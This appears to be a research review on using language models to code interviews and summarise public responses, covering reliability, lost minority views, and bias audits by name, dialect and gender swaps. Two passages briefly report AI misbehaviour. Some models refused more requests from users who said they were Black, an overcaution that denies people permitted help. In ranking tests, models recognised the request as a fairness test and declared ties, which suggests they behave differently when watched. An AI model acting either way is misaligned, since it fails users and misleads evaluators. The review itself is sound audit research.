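Letting the model reason before it answered raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 0.61 to 0.82 and GPT-5.4 mini's from 0.67 to 0.88. A researcher who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore get much less reliable coding from the same model.

These results don't show whether errors still differ between groups, because the agreement figures cover all the transcripts together and the transcripts have no real speakers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them in English from the researchers' outlines. The results do suggest that differences might remain in recognising discrimination and needs that people express indirectly, where Marston and colleagues found that the models varied. For example, if a clinic turns someone away because of their ethnicity, this codebook puts the case under *inclusivity*,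 and a model that chooses *medical treatment* has missed the discrimination. Only 19 of the 150 transcripts tested this. A model could get a third of them wrong and lose only 4 percentage points of overall agreement, even though all of those errors would concern people who face discrimination.

Evidence on rare codes is mixed. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to apply six codes to 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software projects, judged how new projects were doing. In preliminary tests on emails chosen to contain plenty of examples, F1 scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. For each code, one researcher then checked 60 emails from the full collection to which the model had assigned that code. Around half the assignments were wrong for the two rarest codes, each of which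 applied to about one email in twenty. Only 8% were wrong for *corporate involvement*, which applied to 9% of emails, so a code's clarity matters as well as its rarity.

Many of the errors came from ignoring exclusions in the codebook. *Mentor engagement*, for example, required a judgement of how good a project's mentors were, but the model often assigned it when someone merely mentioned being a mentor. Dunivin and colleagues added a second pass, in which GPT-4o reread each assignment and its original justification and removed the code if no valid reason remained. The F1 score for *mentor engagement* rose from 0.55 to 0.79. The second pass took little extra compute because it covered only the 15% of decisions in which the model had assigned a code. But it can't recover codes the model missed the first time, and a group whose members express themselves indirectly may be harmed more by missed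 codes than by wrongly added ones.

*When LLMs fall short in Deductive Coding* (2025) reports the opposite problem. The models neglected rare codes that were important to the theory, and agreement with human coders on them often fell almost to zero. The models also tended to rely on a code's name instead of its definition. The results may conflict because the tasks had different formats. A model that considers each code separately has a chance to add a rare code to every answer, whereas a model that chooses among many codes may pick a more familiar one instead. Because the error can go in either direction, an analyst has to check both the answers that received a rare code and a sample of those that didn't.

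### When a model may judge a group's view better than people

The strongest recent argument for using models concerns a related task. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines estimates of how a group would judge something on average, such as what percentage of women would find an online comment toxic. Human annotators and models must both estimate that percentage without observing it directly, and the model's estimate may be more accurate.

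Amin and colleagues split an annotator's systematic error into representation bias, which comes from a distorted picture of who is in the group, and processing bias, which comes from turning that picture into a judgement badly. In their example, an older person estimating how young people would react to the slang word "slay" may think only of the few young people they know (representation bias) and may also hear the word as violent when young speakers mean it as praise (processing bias).

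The two add up, so with r for representation bias and p for processing bias, the squared error they cause is:

(r + p)² = r² + p² + 2rp

If both biases are 0.1, the result is 0.04, twice what the two would contribute separately. If one is 0.1 and the other is −0.1, they cancel. Amin and colleagues argue that in people the two biases tend to have the same sign, because the same background shapes whom they know and how they judge. In a model, the first bias depends mostly on the training text and the second on later tuning and the prompt, so they are less likely to reinforce each other. The experiments are consistent with this account but don't measure the two biases separately.

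A model can also estimate a group's opinion more accurately than a single member's answer does, even if the model is biased. Suppose 60% of a group would call a comment toxic. Estimating that figure from one member's yes or no gives an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging the answers of six members reduces the error to 0.04, the same as that of a model that is consistently wrong by 20 percentage points. In the experiment, which used 120 comments, one answer from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct human answers.

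The advantage has limits that matter for refugees. On a separate set of ratings of chatbot conversations, the model's error grew as groups became more specific and was generally larger for less common groups. People were also better than most models at judging which comments men and non-binary people would see differently. Rohingya parents in Bangladesh are a specific group that rarely appears in training text, so these results suggest that their views are among those a model would estimate worst.

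Coding an interview also differs from estimating a group's opinion. The sociologists had to decide what one parent meant, and the average view of similar parents can't replace her answer. A model that relied on the group average whenever an answer was unclear might estimate the group's views quite well and still produce stereotyped codes for individuals. Reasoning can affect the two tasks differently. It raised reliability in the humanitarian coding test, but Amin and colleagues found that it could worsen estimates of a group's opinion, because the models drifted from predicting what people would think to applying a rule, which is what deductive coding requires.

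The split between representation and processing still helps find the source of differential error. In Amin and colleagues' experiments, rewording the prompt shifted a model's bias considerably and sometimes reversed it. An analyst whose codes fail the regression test can therefore correct a code's definition, for instance by removing professional success from the definition of "secular aspirations", and rerun the test on the same interviews. If the difference in errors between refugees and hosts shrinks, the wording caused part of it. If it doesn't, the analyst can next try a different model, a better translation and more human coding of the group with the larger errors.

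## Summarising many responses: how minority views drop out

Even if a model codes every answer correctly, a minority view can disappear when the analyst condenses the results into a page. Suppose the health service has 1,000 survey answers, and 30 people (3%) write that they can't speak freely to the doctor because somebody else is in the room. Their answers are clear, but the summary could still leave the view out because it is rare.

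### Batches, merges and cut-offs

The health service's script sends the answers to a model in 20 batches of 50 and asks for the main points of each batch. To keep out stray remarks, the prompt tells the model to list a point only if at least three people make it. The 30 people with this view average 1.5 per batch, and by chance only about 19% of batches, roughly four of the 20, contain three or more of them. The script then merges the 20 lists and keeps the points found on at least half of them. This view is on only about four lists, so the script drops it. It could reach ten lists only if the 30 people happened to fall into ten groups of exactly three, and the odds against that are more than a billion to one.

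Each rule looks reasonable alone, but together they are far stricter than "at least three people", since they can exclude a point that 30 people made. A view held by about 5.3% of people has only a 50% chance of getting onto a batch's list, while one held by 10% gets onto 89% of the lists. If the script counted mentions across all 1,000 answers before dropping anything, the view would easily pass the same cut-off of three. The first stage would then be much longer, because it would have to pass on points that only one person made.

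Merging similar points can remove a view while appearing to keep it. "My daughter is in the room" and "I don't trust the app with my records" could both become *privacy concerns*. The merged point has plenty of support, but a manager who reads it may buy better encryption, which wouldn't help the first respondent. Length limits remove points by rank instead of by share of responses. A summary with room for eight points leaves out the ninth-ranked one, however many people made it.

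Some tools summarise only a few responses. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, which lets residents search comments from city council meetings. For each issue, it summarises ten comments that it rates as relevant, ignoring any shorter than 200 characters. If the ten were drawn at random, a view held by 3% of speakers would be absent about 74% of the time. Selecting by relevance could include such a view more or less often than that. A tool can instead sort all the opinions by topic and sentiment, then pick a balanced subset. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026), this method covered more topics than random sampling did, though it can only preserve a minority view that has its own category.

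Input order may also matter. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion (one supporting abortion rights, one neutral, one opposed) in all six possible orders. The prompt asked for a neutral overview that fairly represented all sides. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the overviews were closer to whichever article came first. The effect was modest. Position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity, and the effect didn't appear reliably on measures of shared wording or factual consistency. The result may also not apply to summaries of a thousand short answers, since each set contained only three long articles.

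### DeliberationBank

The largest test with short answers is DeliberationBank, a dataset introduced in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). It contains 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, with 300 different people answering each of ten questions. Five questions were open-ended, such as how AI had changed the person's life, and five had two sides, such as whether tariffs would help or harm the country. Five models wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions.

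To judge the summaries, the researchers recruited 4,500 more people, six for each summary. Each person first wrote their own opinion on the question. They then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers gave general-purpose models the same task, along with the person's written opinion. The models' ratings matched people's poorly, with a correlation below 0.4 on every quality tested, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of that gap is probably noise, because only one person gave each rating and feeling represented is subjective. Still, an analyst who asks a chatbot whether a summary is fair to everyone shouldn't put much trust in the answer.

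The researchers therefore trained a small model on the human ratings. Its ratings had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's, which is better but still moderate. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, its correlation for representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20. The results below come from topics the model was trained on, but another team couldn't simply reuse it for its own consultation.

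The researchers used this judge to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. The average scores were quite close, ranging from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. Scores rose as the number of opinions given to the models increased to about 100, then levelled off.

The researchers defined a minority in two ways. First, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. All the models represented those who said yes less well than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Second, they used a program to pick out opinions on all ten questions whose meaning was unusual compared with the others. The average gap was 0.036, and it ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across the models. When the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random,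 the average gap was 0.001.

These numbers look small partly because the researchers rescaled the ratings before training the judge. On the original scale of 1 to 5, 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point and 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point. The shortfall is consistent but far from total, and an average can't show whether many people's views were represented slightly less well or a few people's were left out entirely.

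Each definition also misses part of what an analyst needs. People can be wrong about what most of the country thinks, and an opinion that is unpopular nationally may be common in the dataset. The program may have flagged answers that were just rambling or off topic, which a good summary should leave out. Because both methods found underrepresentation, I consider it well supported for these 2025 models, but its size is much less certain.

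The researchers had GPT-5 Mini and a Qwen3 model summarise 500 and then 1,000 comments, and found no consistent link between a comment's place in the list and how well the summary represented it. The paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but this test doesn't support that. One likely reason for the result is repetition. If 200 people say that tariffs raise prices, the model can overlook one of them and still include the point. A view that only three people hold is easier to lose, and its loss would barely change an average over all comments.

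### Speakers missing from parliamentary summaries

Omissions are easier to detect in a summary of a parliamentary debate, because each speech is long and belongs to a named person. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches.

They first showed why ordinary similarity scores are a poor test of whether a summary includes every speaker. In a toy debate about spending money on doughnuts, a summary that left out one of the three speakers scored 0.71 on a standard measure, while a legitimate paraphrase that included everyone scored only 0.62. So they had another model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and compared the result with the original speech. Speakers missing from the summary scored close to zero. Three people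 checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and found 96% of them accurate.

In the simplest method, a model summarised the whole debate at once. In hierarchical summarising, the model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal). It then summarised all the positions together, all the arguments together and so on, and finally combined these summaries into one text. The scores below are calculated from the regression coefficients that Cunningham and colleagues published.

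| Model | Whole debate at once: first / middle / last speaker | In steps: first / middle / last speaker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

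Working in steps made every model cover the speakers more evenly, but partly because it covered the first speaker less well. The two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, still represented all speakers badly. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the order effect, and with GPT-5 it lowered scores throughout the debate.

The steps didn't remove the other gaps that Cunningham and colleagues found. The Claude models represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, even when working from the Parliament's official English translations. Part of the loss may have occurred in those translations, some of which went through a third language. The measurement may also explain part of it, because the program that compared the English summaries with speeches in other languages may work less well in smaller ones, such as Estonian.

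Left-of-centre parties also fared better in Claude's summaries, and in Phi-4's once the stepwise method had reduced the order effect. The difference was mainly in how much of a speech the summaries included, and much less in whether they distorted it. The comparison adjusted only for speaking order, but parties also differ in the languages their members speak and in how long and specific their speeches are, so the result doesn't establish that the models favoured left-wing opinions themselves.

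### Combining opinions before writing

A summarising model normally determines the group's overall view and puts it into words in a single step. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) separated the two tasks, using film reviews. A model first recorded each critic's verdict on up to seven aspects, such as plot, performances and pacing. A formula then combined the verdicts, and a model turned the result into prose.

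The formula considers every possible description of the film and picks the one with the lowest total disagreement:

D = f(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

Here d₁ is the number of aspects on which the description contradicts the first critic, and f is the rule for combining these numbers. The choice of f strongly affects whether minority views survive. Suppose three critics like the pacing and one finds it slow. If f adds up the disagreements, "good pacing" scores 1 and "slow pacing" scores 3, so the combined verdict is "good" and the dissenting view is lost. This amounts to a majority vote, which the method was supposed to avoid. If f instead takes the largest single disagreement, both descriptions score 1, and because the method averages ties, the verdict becomes "mixed".

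Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the finished summaries from 1 to 10. The comparison below is with a method that gives a model all the reviews and asks it to combine them.

| Model writing the summary | Showing disagreement: fused directly | Showing disagreement: combined first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama 8B | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

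The gains for the Llama models are very large, but a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had first processed the source text for them, so the table partly compares a small model with a large one. GPT-5 became worse at showing disagreement. Aghaebe and colleagues also inspected summaries for 50 films and saw much the same pattern as in the scores, though they had picked films on which the methods clearly diverged. For interviews, the fixed list of aspects is probably the bigger obstacle. The method leaves out a critic's remark about the music because music is not on the list, and it would leave out a patient's remark about who was in the room unless someone had already listed that aspect.

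### What fair representation could mean

A lower score for minority views isn't necessarily unfair. If each view should get space in proportion to the number of people who hold it, the 30 people (3% of respondents) should get nine words of a 300-word summary.

Voting researchers have developed more exact versions of proportionality. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) explains one called justified representation. If n people give their views and a summary has room for k opinions, any group of at least n/k people who all support the same opinion is entitled to representation. With 1,000 people and ten opinions, a group needs at least 100 members. The 30 patients would be entitled to representation only if the summary listed at least 34 opinions.

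Even then the guarantee is weak, because it requires only that one member of the group supports one of the selected opinions, which may not be the opinion the group shares. It would be met if just one of the 30 patients also liked saving the bus fare. A stricter version assigns every person to one of the selected opinions, with equal numbers assigned to each, so that a couple of popular opinions can't represent everyone.

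Hafid and colleagues compared rules for selecting opinions about the right to protest. On the two more divisive questions, picking the most popular opinions left about as many people, or more, with nothing they supported as picking at random did. The proportional rules did much better when only a few opinions could be shown. These rules choose among opinions people wrote, and they require data on who agrees with which opinions, which an ordinary survey doesn't record. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) extends guarantees of proportional representation to statements selected with the help of a language model, but the strength of those guarantees depends on how accurately the model answers the questions it is given.

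A simpler rule is guaranteed mention, which gives every distinct view at least one sentence and states how many people expressed it, so that readers don't mistake three people for half the sample. This rule suits a consultation, where people reasonably expect to find their objection somewhere in the report. It makes the report longer, and somebody still has to decide whether two views are distinct, which is the step that went wrong with *privacy concerns*.

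A third possibility is to weight views by importance. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) describes US environmental reviews in which experts sort the substantive parts of public letters by subject and set aside the rest for a more general reply. Under a rule like this, one letter about a contaminated well could outweigh hundreds that simply oppose the project. The danger is that whoever defines "substantive" can choose a definition that excludes an inconvenient group's views from the summary.

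Qualitative researchers often go further and build an argument around a single case. Only one patient in the forty stopped confiding in the doctor, but that case might be the most important finding in the study because it shows how help with technology can damage care. A proportional summary would suit a report to managers on what most patients want, but not an analysis of that case. Because a model given no rule for what to include will still apply one, the analyst has to choose the rule before seeing the summary and put it in the prompt.

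### Tracing every point

Many tools now link each claim in a summary to its source. VoicesView links claims to recordings of the comments, and *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system for a European Union consultation on digital fairness that ties every extracted item to a verbatim quotation. Such links help a reader catch invented claims but can't reveal omissions, because a comment left out of the summary has no link.

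To find omissions, the analyst has to trace in the opposite direction, from each response to the summary sentence that covers it, and list the responses with no match. In *Voice to Vision*, Hughes, Overney and colleagues (2025) built a system that connects residents' comments to the outputs of neighbourhood planners, because residents often couldn't tell whether their feedback had influenced anything. The health service could do this tracing in a spreadsheet. If 150 of its 1,000 answers had no match, someone could read those 150 in an afternoon and would soon notice that 30 of them described the same problem.

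It's safer to trace individual points than whole responses. The patient with the daughter also mentioned the bus fare, so a check of whole responses would match that answer to "patients save on travel" and mark the whole answer as covered. A model can propose the matches if it quotes both the response and the summary sentence and is allowed to answer "none". But model judges performed weakly on DeliberationBank, which is a reason to check a random sample by hand, including some of the matches. If one match in ten is too loose, a sample of 50 matches will almost certainly contain at least one of them. The broadest sentences in the summary deserve extra attention, because almost any comment about privacy will match "some patients raised concerns about privacy".

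## Testing a model's slant without an answer key

The regression test in the Rohingya study required sociologists to code hundreds of interviews first, and any mistakes they made carried over into the test. A summary of someone's life has no correct version to compare against. An analyst can still compare the model's output with its source, or with the output the same model gives when one detail about the speaker changes. If that detail shouldn't matter and the output changes anyway, the analyst has found a slant without deciding what the right output was.

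### Building a positionality portrait

Subbiah and colleagues combined both comparisons in what they call a positionality portrait, a profile of how a model tends to interpret data. They suggest that researchers publish one for each new dataset, alongside their own positionality statement.

The team's interviews came from the Foley Longitudinal Study of Adulthood, in which psychologists asked Americans to imagine their life as a book and describe its chapters. A program could locate the answer in 154 of 163 interviews. The answers averaged about 3,500 words, including the interviewer's questions. The participants were 57% white and 43% Black, and 64% were women. The transcripts aren't online, so the models had not seen them in training. Privacy rules prevented the team from using commercial services, so it ran three small open models on its own machines: Llama 3B, Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, where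 the number gives the billions of parameters.

Each model summarised every life story five times. The prompt was to write five to seven sentences on how the person finds meaning in life, followed by a list of core values, which served as the themes.

Programs then compared the summaries with what the person had said, measuring shared wording, similarity of meaning and emotional tone. For tone, they used word lists that score qualities such as how pleasant or powerful a word is, or whether it concerns family. The change in each score is the difference between summary and source, divided by the average of the two. If 2% of a woman's words concern family and 4% of the words in her summaries do, the change is 2 / 3, or 0.67. The team averaged these changes for Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

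Comparing changes is fairer than comparing the summaries directly, because the groups may talk about different things. Faith appeared more often in the summaries of Black participants, for example, but 71% of them had described themselves as very spiritual, compared with 26% of white participants.

For the second part of the portrait, the team repeated the summaries with one extra sentence in the prompt, such as "The interviewee is a Black man." The transcripts stayed the same, so any consistent change in the themes had to come from that sentence. For each theme and group, the formula is:

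shift = (S − B) / N

N is the number of people in the group. B is the number for whom the theme appears in at least one of the five ordinary summaries, and S is the same count when the prompt states the person's race and gender. Suppose a group has 30 people, and "personal growth" appears for 18 of them in the ordinary summaries but for 12 when the prompt states their race and gender. The shift is (S − B) / N = (12 − 18) / 30 = −0.20.

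Counting a theme once per person, no matter how many of their five summaries list it, can hide a large change in a common theme. If a model lists growth in 60% of its ordinary summaries of each person and in 40% of the others, the share of people with at least one mention falls only from 99% to 92%. A drop from 20% to 10% would look much larger, because that share would fall from 67% to 41%. Anyone copying the method should also report the average share of summaries that list the theme, which is closer to what the captions of the published charts describe.

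### What the life stories showed

Resilience, family and personal growth were the most common themes overall, probably both because the models tend towards positive readings and because the prompt asked about meaning and values, which made them less likely to list "grief".

When the prompt stated race and gender, all three models identified self-awareness or some form of growth less often for Black men. The other shifts were less consistent. Llama 8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women, and Llama 3B listed perseverance less often for Black women. Twenty themes, four groups and three models make 240 comparisons, and chance alone would make a dozen or more look significant. The paper reports no correction for this. The result for Black men is more credible because it recurred in every model, though two of the three are Llamas and the result combines several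 related themes.

Compared with the source, the summaries also made white men's stories more positive and raised their apparent competence most, while Black men gained more in warmth. They emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women. These results are harder to interpret because a model that gives every story the same upbeat tone changes a sad story more than a happy one. If one group told sadder stories, its summaries would show a larger change even though the model treated everyone alike. Subbiah and colleagues say that many of the shifts are small and that some of the models may still be good enough to use.

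Three psychology researchers (a doctoral student and two undergraduates) then read eight of the interviews in full, two for each combination of race and gender, and rated the faithfulness of the ordinary summaries from 1 to 4. The percentages are the share of summaries in which they saw a stereotype.

| Model | Faithfulness: women / men | Gender stereotypes: women / men | Racial stereotypes: Black / white |
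|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 2.96 / 2.46 | 8% / 25% | 8% / 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 2.92 / 2.50 | 12% / 33% | 21% / 0% |
| Llama 8B | 3.54 / 2.71 | 8% / 33% | 21% / 0% |

The lower scores for men are surprising, but they come from only four men, and one or two unusual life stories could have caused them. The raters agreed on a score 58% of the time, and their ratings matched the programs' results only loosely. The raters scored Llama 8B's summaries of Black participants as less warm than those of white participants (2.25 against 2.75), whereas the program had measured the larger gain in warmth for Black men. Both results can be right, because the raters judged the finished summary and the program measured the change from the source.

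The raters' written comments are the most useful part of the study. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. One summary described a father's murder matter-of-factly, and another omitted the sexual abuse that a woman had discussed in depth. A Black participant described having few positive interactions with white people while growing up, and a summary turned this into "hatred for white people". The raters had mistakenly believed that the summaries covered the whole interview, so the team dropped its questions about omissions and removed the affected comments. In the comments that remained, raters still frequently complained about omissions.

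Subbiah and colleagues suggest, on weak evidence, that larger models may be more biased. They base this on Llama 3B producing the fewest stereotypes, but the gap between it and the other two models is roughly one flag from one rater in each category, and all three are tiny compared with current commercial models. Nobody has published a portrait of a leading 2026 model on material like this, so we don't know how one would do.

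A portrait also can't show which version of a summary is better, because identity can be a legitimate clue to meaning. For example, if a Black man says that staff always watch him in shops, a reader who knows his race may understand him better. Because the main results compare groups, they barely reveal a fault that affects everyone equally, so a model that left every death out of every summary could look even-handed.

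### Swapping names and dialects

An identity-swap test changes only a cue to the speaker's identity in a text, such as a name. It doesn't require real people from each group, so differences between the groups' stories can't confound the comparison.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind for text coding. The test covered 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and collected more than 4 million yes-or-no judgements.

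In the first experiment, Törnberg inserted names into 211 short self-introductions, such as "Hi, I'm [name]. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Each of the five groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) had 40 names. The models answered 39 questions, including whether the person was intelligent, lazy or hireable. For each question, the gap is the share of yes answers for minority names minus the share for White names.

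The second experiment used pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). AAVE has its own consistent grammar, including forms such as "ain't nobody" and "he be working". The experiment used 15 pairs of introductions, 20 pairs of angry or frustrated messages, and 16 questions. Here are the average gaps on five questions that both experiments included.

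| Question | Black name instead of White name | African American instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −0.009 | −0.774 |
| Educated speaker? | −0.020 | −0.688 |
| Hireable? | +0.031 | −0.305 |
| Self-disciplined? | −0.060 | −0.148 |
| Poor? | +0.005 | +0.078 |

A gap of −0.774 means the share of yes answers fell by 77 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick judged 94% of the standard texts professional in tone and none of the African American ones. It also judged the speaker likely to have been in prison for 22% of the African American texts and none of the standard ones.

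Most name effects were small. Of 2,964 combinations of model, question and group, 116 (4%) showed a statistically significant gap after correction for the number of tests. Törnberg emphasizes how often the models agreed. For instance, 18 of 19 rated people with Black names as more aggressive, though the average gap was only 0.012. But all the models saw the same names, so their agreement could partly reflect quirks in the name lists. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which also suggest an older person, and the Arab list includes Arlene and Rajesh.

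The introductions also contain almost no evidence of whether somebody is lazy or hireable, and Törnberg deliberately removed any words that would show it. A model that has to answer anyway can only guess, so the name probably influences its answer more than it would in an interview with real evidence. A code such as *saves travel cost* should therefore be much safer than *low motivation*.

### How far to trust the dialect gap

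Törnberg rightly argues that no linguistic fact justifies a penalty for tone or education, since African American English follows rules like any other variety. But "professional tone" depends on how a text sounds, and a model could code a text as unprofessional because it has learned how employers usually judge dialect. A researcher who used that code would measure the prejudice along with the tone. The smaller gaps on intelligence (−0.179) and anger (+0.153) are harder to justify, because the content was the same in both versions.

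Two features of the design affect the size of the gap, probably in opposite directions. Each model saw ten texts at a time in a random mixture of the two varieties. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. Rating the two versions together produced larger gaps than rating them separately, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. The bias remained when the models saw one tweet at a time, so Törnberg's mixed batches may have exaggerated the gap but are unlikely to have created it.

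Törnberg also made the African American versions by applying grammatical rules to standard sentences. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that artificial dialect understates the effect of real speech, and starts from 17,479 real tweets instead. When six open models labelled the tweets and their standard English translations as positive, negative or neutral, the label differed for 15% to 53% of pairs. Dialect bias doesn't explain all of these differences, because the two least consistent models also often gave different labels to two African American versions of the same tweet. When a model gave both of those versions the same label, it still labelled the standard version differently 13% to 48% of the time.

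### Why an audit of names can pass a biased model

Testing Törnberg's 19 models only for whether they mark down applicants with Black names would have missed that they rated speakers of African American English much less hireable. All 19 rated applicants with Black names slightly more hireable than applicants with White names, and the advantage for Arab names was larger (+0.076).

Törnberg suggests that because hiring discrimination based on names is well known and easy to check, developers have trained it away, and even overcorrected, without correcting for less visible cues. He had no access to the training, so this is a guess, but it fits other evidence. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models on paired résumés and found that the bias had reversed between generations, with newer models favouring Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

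In still newer models, the name effect may be close to zero. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on job applications, loan files and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable effect of race or gender. In rankings of four candidates, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any name did.

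That result is encouraging for names, but it doesn't cover dialect. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), ten models associated African American English and a Nigerian vernacular with more negative housing-related adjectives than the same content in standard American English. The models did not consistently penalize Standard Nigerian English, which signals the same nationality as the vernacular but carries more prestige. They therefore seem to respond to a dialect's status as well as to the group it suggests.

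In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently different cues to a user's race change a model's answers. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models, including GPT-5.2, and signalled race through a name, dialect, past conversations or a direct statement. They then compared the answers with those to the same requests without a cue. Black and White versions of the same cue changed the answers in almost the same way (a correlation of 0.98), while different kinds of cue for the same group agreed much less (0.66). Dialect agreed least with the others, at 0.49. The kind of cue therefore mattered more than the race it signalled, and a result for names is weak evidence of how dialect would change the answers.

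Stating someone's race is a different test from changing their dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but almost none when the request was in African American English. Those cues described the user, not an interviewee, so the results may not carry over to coding. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat the second part of the positionality portrait, which states race outright, as a check on dialect.

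*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten audit tools to ten leading models. The tools could detect bias, but their rankings of the models by bias mostly differed. A researcher choosing a model for interviews therefore can't rely on a published ranking and has to test the model on interviews.

### Swapping gender in real care records

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) is the published example closest to ordinary qualitative work. It used social workers' descriptions of older people's needs from a London council. Rickman had a model rewrite each description with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and kept only the pairs whose sentences still matched in number and length, which left 617. Four models then summarised both versions of each description.

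Before comparing the summaries, Rickman tested three sentiment-scoring programs on the original pairs. He dropped one because it scored the same description differently depending on the person's gender. Without this check, he could have mistaken that program's bias for bias in the summarising model.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or individual words, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma's summaries used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. They called men's medical histories "complex" more often than women's, and 18 of their 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Council staff who allocate care from such summaries could easily underestimate the woman's needs.

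Gemma's summaries of men were more negative than its summaries of women, but they also described the illnesses more fully. An analyst who looked only at the sentiment scores could wrongly conclude that the model was unfair to men. Anyone who runs this test should read some of the pairs before deciding which group the model treats worse.

Averages can also miss a change altogether. If a swap turns ten answers from yes to no and ten others from no to yes, the average gap is zero even though 20 answers changed. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of models that rank emergency patients by urgency, changing the patient's gender changed 9.9% of one model's answers and 12.7% of another's, with little overall lean towards men or women. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that names affected résumé summaries mainly in extreme cases, which averages miss.

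Swap tests leave out passages that can't be swapped. Rickman removed records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because changing the gender would not produce a comparable situation. The comparison needed this to be fair, but a model's assumptions about gender may do the most harm in those records. Swap tests also can't reveal a fault that affects both versions, so a model that misses the silence in front of the doctor for both men and women would pass.

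### A small version for one project

The health service could run both tests on its forty interviews in a few days. It should use the same model, settings and prompt as in the planned analysis, since a result for another prompt may not apply.

For the portrait, the analyst picks a characteristic that might affect the reading, such as age, and has the model summarise each transcript five times with the characteristic left out of the prompt and five times with it included. A third set of five, again without it, shows how much the themes vary when the prompt stays the same. Suppose the theme *independence* disappears for eight of the 20 older patients when the prompt gives their age, and appears for one other. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. Before relying on such a result, the analyst should check that the theme shifts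 again with a reworded prompt. If stating age does matter, the analyst can delete lines such as "P14, female, 78", which open many transcripts, before giving the text to the model.

The swap test needs passages in which the analyst can change the cue without having to change anything else. In the interview about help with video appointments, "my daughter" can become "my son". For a dialect swap, the analyst could use the patient who goes in for his feet and change "next door's lad showed me what to press" to "my neighbour's son showed me which button to press". It is better to start from real dialect and write the standard version than to invent dialect, and someone who speaks the dialect should check that both versions mean the same thing. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers checked 2,000 examples and gave the same verdict on meaning for 91% of them.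 The transcripts must also have kept the dialect. For the interviews with gunshot survivors, Zhu and colleagues had researchers fluent in African American English review what the student transcribers had typed.

Each version should go to the model in a separate conversation. Vohra and Ravikiran found that when models ranked candidates who differed only in name, they declared a tie every time and nearly always recognised the request as a test of fairness. The analyst should also run each version several times and use the most common answer, and compare some passages with identical copies to see how often the code changes when the text doesn't. The comparison should include both versions of every passage. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, an apparent racial gap of 0.32 points shrank to 0.01 once they compared the same applications.

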